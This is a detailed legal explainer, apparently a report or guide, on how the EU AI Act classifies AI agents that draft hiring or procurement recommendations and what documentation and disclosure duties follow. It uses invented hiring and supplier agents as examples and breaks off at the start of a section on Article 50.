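# Transparency and documentation duties under the EU AI Act for AI agents that prepare or influence business decisions

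## What is an AI agent in law, and which parts of the AI Act apply to it?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, requires openness about systems that talk to people or generate content, and barely regulates most other software. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and, among other changes, gave companies more time before the high-risk duties begin.

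Companies now use AI agents to prepare or influence business decisions. An agent is an AI system that plans a task, calls tools such as databases or email, and carries out several steps with little human involvement. It may screen job applicants, assess borrowers or compare suppliers, and then give a manager a draft recommendation to approve. The manager, a rejected applicant and a public authority may each want to know what the agent did and why. How much a company must disclose, document, log or explain depends first on how the law classifies the agent and which role each company holds.

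### How an agent works

Two invented agents will serve as examples throughout. Neither describes a real product.

- The hiring agent: a software company builds it on another firm's language model and sells it to an employer. For one vacancy it reads 200 applications, searches for further information, scores the candidates and proposes ten of them with reasons. Once a recruiter approves, it emails the ten.
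- The supplier agent: a manufacturer's own IT department builds it, also on another firm's language model. It compares the bids for a parts contract and drafts an award recommendation for a purchasing manager.

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or send an email. An agent adds software that can do these things and that runs the model in a loop.

The recruiter starts the loop by giving the model the goal of finding the ten best candidates for this job description. The model writes a plan, for instance to read every application, check unclear points, score and rank. It then produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as "open application 37". The surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Suppose application 37 mentions a welding certificate without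 a date. The model may revise its plan and call a search tool to check a public register for the certificate. If the search finds nothing, the model may try a second source or mark the certificate as unconfirmed. After several hundred such turns, it produces the ten names with scores and reasons. Once the recruiter approves, the software executes one more set of tool calls to send the emails.

The model, not a programmer, decided during the run that application 37 would get a web search and application 38 would not. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern through five features: planning, using external tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each, taking actions that change something outside the system, and adjusting to results. They regard tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language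 model.

### Why an agent is an "AI system"

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system, and the definition has seven parts. The hiring agent fits them all.

The agent is "machine-based", since it runs on computers. It has some autonomy because it picks its own searches, although it needs the recruiter's approval before it sends anything. The Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that wait for a human at every step and agents that never wait. A system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional, though an agent that keeps notes from earlier runs would show it. The agent has an objective, which the recruiter typed in. It infers from its input how to generate a recommendation, one of the four kinds of output the Act lists, along with predictions, content and decisions. The recommendation can influence "physical or virtual environments",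 most clearly when the emails are sent.

Nannini and colleagues reach the same result for agents in general. A product that does not infer falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, and Recital 12 accordingly excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A script that discards every application without a degree is therefore not an AI system, even if its vendor sells it as an "agent". The hiring agent as a whole would still be an AI system if it used such a script as one of its tools.

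The European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act Service Desk. It says agents are "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act". The existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (a model able to do many different tasks) cover them, so the rules for both apply. The Commission adds that people use the term "agent" inconsistently and that its regulatory considerations are "only preliminary at this stage".

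Article 3(1), which is binding law, determines whether the Act applies to agents. It is still unclear how particular duties work for a system that chooses its own steps, for example how much of a run a log must capture or when a gradual change in behaviour amounts to a new product. Nannini and colleagues complained in April 2026 that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on agents, tool use or changes in behaviour during operation. The Service Desk answer is newer in parts, since it gives the amended dates, but it does not provide this guidance.

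The AI Act did not mention agents until July 2026, when an EU amending regulation added Annex XIV. This annex lists codes that show which kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. Notified bodies are independent organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. The Act's only mention of agents is in code AIH 0401, which covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". The annex does not define the term or create duties for anyone who builds or uses an agent. The code's scope is somewhat unclear, because an agent that runs on a general-purpose model also seems to fit code AIH 0301, which covers systems based on such models. This hardly matters for the two examples, because among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body.

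### Model and system, provider and deployer

When a firm builds an agent on another firm's language model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model falls under Chapter V, which places duties on the company that offers it. The agent, with its interface and tools, falls under the rules for systems. Nannini and colleagues call the two "two distinct regulatory objects". Even good documentation for the model therefore does not fulfil the duties for the agent. The model's maker can describe how it trained and tested the model, but it does not know which register the hiring agent searches or how the agent turns a CV into a score.

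Agents affect the model rules at one point. According to the European Commission's answer, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk, the class with the strictest duties. Those duties fall on the model's maker, not on the employer that uses the hiring agent.

For AI systems, the Act distinguishes two main roles. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional activity. For the hiring agent, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter acts for the employer and so is neither. The 200 applicants are affected persons, meaning people about whom someone makes a decision using the system's output.

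The manufacturer with the supplier agent is both a provider and a deployer. It never sells the agent, but "putting into service" in the Act includes first use for one's own purposes, so a company that builds an agent for itself is also its provider. Having both roles adds few duties for the supplier agent, because Annex III does not list choosing suppliers as a high-risk use. If the same IT department built a hiring agent, the manufacturer would have to produce the provider's full documentation and also meet the duties of an employer that uses the agent.

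Roles can also change after the sale. For example, the employer might have bought a general office agent and then set it up to rank applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The European Union's amendment specifies that the original provider must then cooperate closely, hand over sufficient technical documentation, report known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors of general office agents have good reason to include that restriction in their terms. A customer that ignores it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has no claim under this rule to the documents it needs.

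The provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The hiring agent's provider therefore needs a written agreement with the model's maker and, on the Act's plain wording, with any firm whose search service the agent calls. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

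The law treats the two examples differently, even though they may run on the same model and in the same loop. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's regulatory profile depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They class recruitment agents as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III. An exemption for systems that only prepare an assessment can change that classification.

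### Which duties apply, and from when

The table lists the main groups of duties. The dates for high-risk systems and for marking generated content come from the EU's amending regulation, as published in the Official Journal. The amendment did not change the general starting date of 2 August 2026 or the date for general-purpose models, so both come from the original Article 113, which Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* reproduces. The deadline for older models comes from EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated law.

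| Covers | Main duties, in outline | Applies from | If already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI system | No prohibited practices (Article 5); measures to support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025; new bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 | No exception |
| Systems that interact with people or generate content | Disclosure and marking (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, Article 50(2) |
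| General-purpose AI models | Documentation of the model and information for companies that build on it; more for models with systemic risk (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025 | Models from before that date: by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Risk management, technical documentation, logging, instructions for use, human oversight; separate duties for deployers (Chapter III) | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly; systems intended for public authorities: by 2 August 2030 |
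| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | As for Annex III systems | 2 August 2028 | As for Annex III systems |

In December 2026, the software company behind the hiring agent must already comply with the AI Act's bans and, wherever the agent deals with people or generates text, with Article 50. The European Commission says the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents, and that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. The literacy duty applies to both the software company and the employer, but since July 2026 it has required only measures to support staff, without guaranteeing a particular level of knowledge. The high-risk duties do not apply to either company yet. Other laws already apply. Nannini and colleagues list the General Data Protection Regulation, including Article 22 on automated decisions,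 among the rules for recruitment agents.

Annex III systems were originally due to comply on 2 August 2026. The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which threatened to raise companies' costs more than keeping the original date could justify. The dates are now fixed and do not depend on whether the standards are ready in time.

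The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers. Some provisions on high-risk systems fall outside those sections, including Article 86 on explanations for affected persons, which applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The more natural reading is that Article 86 has no practical effect on the hiring agent before then, but the amending regulation does not say so expressly.

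### Systems already on the market

The exemption for older high-risk systems could matter a good deal to companies that sell agents. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system from before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union's recitals add that this date test applies to the first unit of a "type and model". If a provider lawfully placed that unit on the market before the date, it may keep selling units of the same type without new duties, as long as the design stays the same.

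If the software company sells the first copy of its hiring agent in March 2027, it can sell the identical product to a new customer in 2029 without having to meet any of the high-risk duties for it. But agents rarely go two years unchanged, because their providers replace the underlying model, add tools and rewrite instructions. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change of design as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. A new language model that scores candidates differently would plausibly count, unlike a corrected spelling mistake in the interface, though neither regulation mentions the case of a new model. A provider that relies on the exemption will in any event need records that show when it first sold the product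 and what it has changed since.

A provider or deployer of a high-risk system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, a deadline that FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives. A city that buys the hiring agent in 2027 therefore has a fixed deadline, unlike a private employer.

### How much weight guidelines, codes and standards carry

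The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Its recitals, including those on older systems, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

Commission guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act. They do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation. However, the amended Article 99(1) requires member states to take the guidelines into account when they set and implement their rules on penalties. The amendment also requires the Commission to write guidelines on the deployer's duties in Article 26, so employers can expect some guidance as well. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in June 2026, when Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) described them. The Service Desk answer on agents ranks below formal guidelines.

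Codes of practice are voluntary. One exists for general-purpose models, and the Commission has more recently published one for Article 50. According to the European Union's recitals, the codes have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity, so a company does not count as compliant just because it follows one. A model provider may still rely on a code to show that it meets its duties if the Commission has assessed that code as adequate.

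Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. They too are voluntary, but unlike codes they carry a presumption of compliance, which means that a provider that follows one counts as compliant unless an authority shows otherwise. Under Article 40(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the presumption applies only if the Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, and only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law before publication. The influence this gives to texts from private bodies has drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman records that one complainant argued to the Commission in May 2025 that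 the drafting must respect transparency and rights of participation.

The standards on logging, transparency and human oversight matter most for an agent provider, but none of the three is ready, based on the available record. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and "FprEN" marks a final draft.

- Logging, European standard: CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Its cover warns that it "is not a European Standard" and may change without notice.
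- Logging, international standard: ISO/IEC 24970 describes general logging capabilities, and prEN 18229-1 refers to it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached its final draft and that neither text was finished. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, gives the international text the year 2026 and still lists the European version as a final draft.
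- Transparency: this is the subject of a separate draft, prEN 18229-2, which appears in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.
- Human oversight: prEN 18229-3 appeared on 7 August 2026, and Germany took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

Older commentary can mislead readers about what prEN 18229-1 covers. In January 2026 that single draft still covered all three subjects, as Nannini and colleagues describe. The committee has since divided the material, and prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging.

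One standard, EN 18286, has been both published and cited in the Official Journal. It covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for keeping its systems compliant. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first published standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert records its citation on 14 October 2026. It is unclear whether following the standard gives providers of high-risk systems a presumption of conformity, because Article 40(1) ties that presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, while the duty to run a quality management system is in Section 3. The standard also does not specify which events the maker of a hiring agent should log.

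The remaining drafts may move quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive round of comments, which would be held over for the next version. That saves months, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Until the Official Journal cites the logging standard, building logs to the draft is sensible but gives a provider no presumption of conformity, so the provider must still show that its logs meet Article 12 itself.

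## When does an agent that only prepares a decision count as high-risk?

Both example agents propose a decision that a person must approve. Under Article 6 of the Act, the hiring agent is high-risk and the supplier agent is not. The human approval has almost no effect on either classification.

The provider determines whether an agent is high-risk before selling it or putting it into service. It compares the agent's intended purpose with the uses in Annex III. If one matches, the agent is high-risk under Article 6(2) unless it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). An agent that profiles people cannot rely on these conditions. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning under Article 6(4) and register the agent in an EU database. These rules apply from 2 December 2027, but a company designing an agent now needs to know the classification earlier because it determines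 how much the company will have to document.

The fullest interpretation of the test so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission took comments until 23 July, according to its Service Desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but that version does not appear to have been published by early December. The draft is not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply, to follow the guidelines.

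### The intended purpose

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The manufacturer's IT department built and described the supplier agent for comparing bids, so that is its intended purpose, even though the model inside it could rank job applicants if someone asked it to.

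The hiring agent is just as easy to classify, since its provider sells it for shortlisting. General office agents are harder. Suppose a vendor advertises an agent for "any task in your company" and never mentions recruitment. The European Commission would treat high-risk uses, particularly feasible and reasonably foreseeable ones, as part of that product's intended purpose unless the vendor consistently excludes them in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's demonstration video showed the agent ranking CVs.

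DLA Piper (2026), by contrast, argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines its specific use, and so defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention and documents. But the Commission's reading has textual problems too. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose, so a use cannot fall within that purpose merely because it is foreseeable. Article 25 also covers customers who turn a general-purpose system that was not high-risk into one that is, a rule that would rarely apply if every broadly marketed product were high-risk from the start.

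The practical argument for the Commission's position is that, without it, a vendor could advertise its agent for everything and leave the high-risk duties to customers who cannot see how the agent works. Under the plain wording of the Act, a vendor that promotes CV ranking has made it an intended purpose. The dispute concerns vendors that neither promote nor exclude such a use. They can avoid it by clearly excluding the use and keeping their marketing consistent with that exclusion.

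### What Annex III covers

Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas. A use missing from the list is not high-risk under Article 6(2), however much money or harm is at stake. The European Commission can amend the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if certain conditions are met. The table sets out the four entries that matter most for business decisions, with the Commission's interpretation of each.

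| Decision | Inside Annex III | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, point 4(a) | Placing targeted job advertisements; filtering applications; scoring or ranking candidates, including freelancers | Checking an advertisement for discriminatory wording; promoting the employer without a specific vacancy |
| Worker management, point 4(b) | Decisions on pay, working time, promotion or dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring or evaluating performance | Allocating tasks by availability, location or a required permit; assigning desks |
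| Credit, point 5(b) | Evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, for example for a loan, a mortgage or housing | Assessing companies; detecting financial fraud; valuing collateral; leisure and travel loans |
| Life and health insurance, point 5(c) | Assessing people's risk or pricing their policies, including private long-term care insurance | Motor and home insurance |

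Some of these distinctions are narrow. An agent that only calculates the interest rate on a consumer loan is outside point 5(b), even if it uses a credit score that someone else produced, but an agent that assesses the borrower and sets the price in one process is inside. The credit entry exempts fraud detection systems only if detecting fraud is their main purpose, and the insurance entry has no such exception. For worker management, the draft sets a threshold of significance. Refusing leave affects the terms of the work relationship, but moving an employee's lunch break within a shift does not.

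The credit and insurance entries concern natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies. They therefore do not cover an agent that judges a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet. Under the Commission's draft, this holds even when the company's owner personally backs the loan. Sole traders are less clear. The draft counts them as natural persons even in their commercial activity, but it also gives the example of a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business and says it is not covered if it uses only business data. A lender that wants to rely on this example should make sure its agent never opens the owner's private bank statements.

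Procurement is not on the list, so using the supplier agent for it does not in itself make the agent high-risk. In a footnote on recruitment, the Commission confirms that a system for evaluating tenders does not become high-risk just because a bidder might be self-employed, provided the system does not in effect select, exclude or evaluate that person instead of the proposal. Suppose a toolmaker who works alone bids for the parts contract, and the supplier agent decides to search the web for former clients' opinions of him. If it then marks down his bid because two of them called him unreliable, it has evaluated a person. The IT department never planned that search, but it could keep the agent within its documented purpose by blocking searches about individuals or limiting the agent to the bid documents.

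Product pricing, investment and corporate strategy are also not listed in Annex III, so agents that advise on them generally fall outside it. Such an agent can still be covered if it also performs a listed task. A ride-hailing company's pricing agent that sets passenger fares is outside Annex III unless it also adjusts each driver's pay according to ratings. An agent that recommends closing a factory is advising on strategy, but it falls under point 4(b) if it also recommends which employees to dismiss.

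The hiring agent fits the wording of point 4(a) almost exactly. On its Service Desk, the European Commission gives the example of a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces rankings such as "top 5 candidates", which recruiters may review and override. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. It gives the same classification to a sourcing tool that applies criteria a recruiter has chosen in advance.

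The recruiter's approval does not affect whether the system matches an Annex III use because, in the European Commission's reading, human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Human oversight is itself a duty for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot avoid that classification by promising it. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement has one limited role in classification, in that its type and degree can help a provider show that the system meets a condition for exemption.

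### The four conditions for exemption

Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls under Annex III but does not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

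- Narrow procedural task, point (a). The system sorts, reformats or files material without judging it. One example checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Another schedules interviews. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" is outside this condition.
- Improving the result of a completed human activity, point (b). A manager writes and finalises a promotion report, and the system then improves the language and flags possibly biased wording. It may refine the result but must not produce a materially different one.
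- Detecting decision-making patterns, point (c). A system checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies after the recruiters have finished. It may point out a deviation, but it must not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
- Preparatory task, point (d). The system does work that comes before an assessment relevant to an Annex III use, such as indexing, searching or linking files.

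The Commission's reading of the preparatory-task exemption excludes most agents that draft recommendations. Recital 53 of the Act requires the possible impact of a preparatory output on the later assessment to be "very low". The Commission infers from this that general input, such as supplementary information for the person deciding, may be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case cannot be, because it "plays a decisive role" in the assessment or decision.

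The draft gives the example of a system that helps an official decide on public benefits. The system supplies the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and perhaps internal guidelines, but does not analyse or evaluate the applicant's case, so its work could count as preparatory. If it added "the applicant appears not to meet the income condition", it would be evaluating the case and would lose the exemption.

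In worker management, the draft exempts a system that turns attendance records entered by employees into monthly reports for managers, without scoring or flagging anyone or making recommendations. A job-description generator may also be exempt if a recruiter has already defined the tasks and qualifications. If the generator chooses the qualifications itself, the Commission would class it as high-risk because that choice affects who can get the job.

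The hiring agent meets none of the conditions. Scoring applicants goes beyond a procedural task, and the agent does it before any human has assessed them, so there is no completed human activity to improve or check. The agent also produces a list of ten applicants with reasons, which is a specific recommendation.

### Systems that profile people

Even if the hiring agent met one of the conditions, it would still be high-risk. Under the last subparagraph of Article 6(3), an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles natural persons. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation. The European Commission breaks that definition into three elements: automated processing, the use of personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

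The hiring agent profiles candidates because it automatically processes their CVs, which are personal data, to evaluate how well each person would do the job. An agent that assesses a consumer's creditworthiness also performs profiling. The rule that profiling makes such agents high-risk is in the Act itself, so a provider of a scoring agent would not benefit if the Commission adopted a more lenient reading of "preparatory" in the final guidelines.

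Sorting people by a recorded characteristic is not necessarily profiling. A system that groups applicants by type of degree makes no prediction or judgement about them. It would be profiling if it inferred from an applicant's degree and two short jobs that they were likely to leave within a year.

An agent can lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the person the decision is about. In one of the draft's examples, a system looks for deviations from earlier recruitment patterns, which could fit the condition in point (c), but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling of the recruiters, so the exemption does not apply. Providers of agents that monitor the quality of human decisions should check for this, because a dashboard that compares named managers can easily become an evaluation of them.

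### Agents made of several parts, and the CV converter

An agent provider might try to divide its product into exempt parts. The hiring agent reads CVs into a database, checks certificates against registers, scores the candidates and sends emails. Of these tasks, only the scoring is clearly high-risk. The register check, taken alone, closely resembles the bar-membership example, and the draft also includes exempt examples similar to the CV reading and the emails.

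The European Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system when they form a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. When the hiring agent looks up the welding certificate from application 37, finds nothing and lowers the applicant's score, the lookup is part of the evaluation.

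Only separable parts of an agent can stay outside the high-risk category. Freshfields calls this a "limited carve-out" for parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work and play no role in the high-risk use. Two paragraphs of the draft differ on how limited it is. The main paragraph on agentic systems requires the linked components to serve a high-risk purpose together. A later one denies the exemption to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that requirement. Taken literally, the later paragraph would make a harmless calendar tool high-risk merely because it is part of an HR agent. It makes more sense as a short reference back to the main rule, and the final version should make that clear.

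Suppose the software company sells a reduced version of the hiring agent that only converts CVs into a standard format. It reads 200 applications in different layouts and languages and enters each applicant's education, jobs, dates and certificates into the same template. It does not search the web, score anyone or propose a list.

The converter plausibly matches point 4(a) because it works on job applications for a vacancy, but it should be exempt. The Commission says that converting file formats, and sorting degrees into standard categories "without applying evaluative weight", may count as preparatory tasks. Elsewhere it lists format changes as narrow procedural tasks. It also describes a system that organises CVs in a searchable database as a narrow procedural task, but cites point (d), the condition for preparatory tasks. The two conditions can overlap, so a careful provider would explain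 in its file why the converter meets both.

The exemption depends on the converter keeping to this limited task, which is harder to guarantee with a language model than with an ordinary format converter. The model might omit the undated welding certificate as unimportant or change "helped run a team of four" to "management experience". Either change could affect who gets an interview. A "seniority level" field that the model infers from the whole CV would be an evaluation and probably profiling. The provider can reduce the risk by using a fixed template, keeping the original wording, linking every entry to its place in the CV and giving the agent no tools beyond reading and writing files.

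If the software company sells the converter as the first stage of a package that also ranks the candidates, the whole package is one high-risk system. The classification is less clear when an employer buys the converter and the ranking tool from different companies. The draft allows the exemption only for functions that do not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" an individual case, and a converter clearly feeds a ranking tool that reads its output. But the converter's provider may not know that the ranking tool exists. Since the Act classifies a system by what its provider intends, the better view is that a converter sold separately keeps its exemption unless its provider markets it for use with ranking tools.

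### When does a draft recommendation "materially influence" the outcome?

According to Recital 53, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of the decision-making. A recommendation is meant to have such an impact, which gives some support to the Commission's broad reading.

The structure of the Act also suggests that a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates, which both come before the decision to hire. If a system lost its high-risk status whenever a person made the final choice, vendors could add an approval button to almost any recruitment tool, and the entry would cover very little. The European Commission accordingly considers it enough that an evaluation "appreciably influences" the process, for instance by producing a shortlist,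 even if it does not directly determine the hiring outcome.

In the hiring example, a formal human decision may mean little to the people affected. The recruiter approves ten names, but the other 190 applicants may have lost their chance without anyone reading their applications, because the agent was bought to save the recruiter that reading. One of the draft's examples is a background check that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews each file, but applicants labelled high risk may be eliminated before the review. How closely people follow recommendations when they do look at the files is an empirical question, and the Commission's classification does not depend on the answer.

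The most serious objection to the Commission's reading is that it judges influence by the type of output, while the Act's test, whether a system materially influences the outcome, seems to concern effects. Under the Commission's reading, a specific recommendation counts as material influence regardless of who receives it or what they do with it. At one employer, a recruiter might approve the agent's list unread, while at another, two recruiters might score every application themselves and look at the agent's list only afterwards. The agent has far less influence at the second employer, yet a provider that designs its product for that use gains no exemption. The condition on improving completed work isn't met because the agent may reach a materially different result, and the condition on detecting patterns isn't met because the agent makes a new assessment instead of comparing the recruiters'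 decisions with earlier ones.

A type-based rule has the advantage that a provider can apply it before the sale. Article 6 requires the provider to classify the system before any customer has used it, when the provider cannot yet know how carefully each customer will read the agent's lists.

The wording of the exemption favours the Commission's view that draft recommendations fall outside it. Point (d) covers tasks preparatory to an assessment, and a recommendation to reject application 37 is already an assessment. Critics can object that a draft recommendation prepares a decision in the ordinary sense, so it is odd to exclude it from an exemption for preparatory tasks.

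The draft is weaker on how the conditions work as a whole. It states that a system meeting any one condition may count as posing no significant risk, and that there is no separate assessment of risk. But it then requires providers to interpret each condition in light of the rule on material influence. A provider whose system performs a narrow procedural task may therefore have to make a further assessment that the draft has just ruled out. The draft also uses "materially", "appreciably", "meaningfully" and "significantly" in different places without explaining whether they set the same threshold.

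Modulos, a compliance vendor, finds that the Commission's draft covers more in several categories, including education, than the text of Annex III first suggested. It also calls the draft "proportionality-heavy", because the list is closed and many support tools fall outside it. Both observations are fair. The credit entry is narrower than a reader might expect, because the Commission excludes credit for leisure travel, premium credit cards and margin trading as non-essential services.

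This debate matters little for agents that score or rank people, because the profiling bar excludes them from the exemption anyway. It matters most for agents that summarise. Suppose another version of the hiring agent writes half a page on each applicant, in alphabetical order, with no scores. If the summaries repeat facts under fixed headings, the agent resembles the exempt CV database. If they include remarks such as "unexplained gap in 2021" or "strong match for the role", it resembles the background check, which the Commission classes as high-risk partly because it raises alerts of this kind. Many real summaries will fall between the two, since condensing six pages into half a page requires choosing what matters. A provider could measure the effect by having recruiters choose from the same applications with and without the summaries, and comparing the shortlists. Neither the Act nor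 the draft requires such a test, but a clear difference between the shortlists would make it hard to claim that the summaries have no material influence.

### What the provider has to write down

The manufacturer's supplier agent falls outside Annex III, so it needs no exemption and the manufacturer has no file to prepare under Article 6(4). A short internal note is still worth having, stating what the agent is for, that it evaluates bids and not people, and which searches it cannot make. The hiring agent needs the full technical documentation of a high-risk system. The CV converter's provider must document the exemption before the sale and register the system.

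According to the European Commission, the assessment should contain four descriptions. For the converter they might read as follows.

- The intended purpose: converting applications into a standard template for recruiters to read.
- Why the system would otherwise be high-risk: it processes job applications in a recruitment procedure, which point 4(a) covers.
- Which condition applies, and why: the work is procedural and preparatory, because the converter changes the layout and adds no scores, labels or recommendations.
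- Why the system does not profile anyone: it copies personal data into fields and draws no conclusions about the applicant.

A provider that claims an exemption states in writing that its product falls within Annex III. If an authority later rejects the exemption, the provider will find it hard to argue that the Annex never applied. A provider with good grounds for placing its system outside Annex III should therefore say so rather than claim an exemption as a precaution. One example is the maker of a tool that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording.

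Under the 2026 amendment, providers must still register exempt systems. In the recitals, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the amendment simplifies the information that providers must enter under Annex VIII. Providers must also still document their assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it. Employers can use the database too, and the Commission encourages companies that buy AI systems to check whether the provider has relied on an exemption.

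An exemption frees both the provider and the deployer, here the employer that uses the converter, from the high-risk duties in Chapter III. That gives providers a strong incentive to claim one, and nobody approves the claim in advance. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can later evaluate a system that its provider has classed as not high-risk and order the provider to bring it into compliance. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, the authority can also impose a penalty.

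A file that was accurate at the time of sale can become wrong after an update. The reasons in the file no longer describe the product if the software company gives the converter a new model that adds remarks on an applicant's suitability, or builds a "best matches first" button at a customer's request. The company should therefore test the converter's output after each change of model, prompt or tool, and repeat the assessment if the output contains anything the original file ruled out.

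## Who must be told that an agent is involved?

Two articles of the AI Act require companies to tell people that an agent is involved. Article 50 covers agents that deal with people or generate text, whether or not they are high-risk, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 26 covers only high-risk agents. It will require the employer that uses the hiring agent to inform applicants and workers, starting on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

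The AI Act does not yet require anyone to tell most of the 200 applicants that an agent scored them. The agent writes only to the ten people it invites, and scoring the other 190 does not count as interacting with them.

| Agent | Who learns of it | What they learn | Who must ensure this | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent | The recruiter | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Software company | 2 August 2026 |
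| Hiring agent | The ten applicants it emails | That the sender is an AI agent and, under Commission guidelines, that it acts for the employer | Software company | 2 August 2026 |
| Hiring agent | All 200 applicants | That they are subject to the use of a high-risk AI system | Employer | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring agent | Employees who may apply for the vacancy, and workers' representatives | The same, before the employer first uses the agent | Employer | 2 December 2027 |
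| Supplier agent | The purchasing manager | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Manufacturer | 2 August 2026 |
| Supplier agent | A bidder's staff, if the agent writes to them | That the sender is an AI agent and, under the guidelines, that it acts for the manufacturer | Manufacturer | 2 August 2026 |
| Supplier agent | Bidders it never contacts | Nothing | Nobody | No date |

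The software company and the manufacturer must also ensure that most of the text their agents write carries a mark that software can detect.

### The four elements of Article 50(1)

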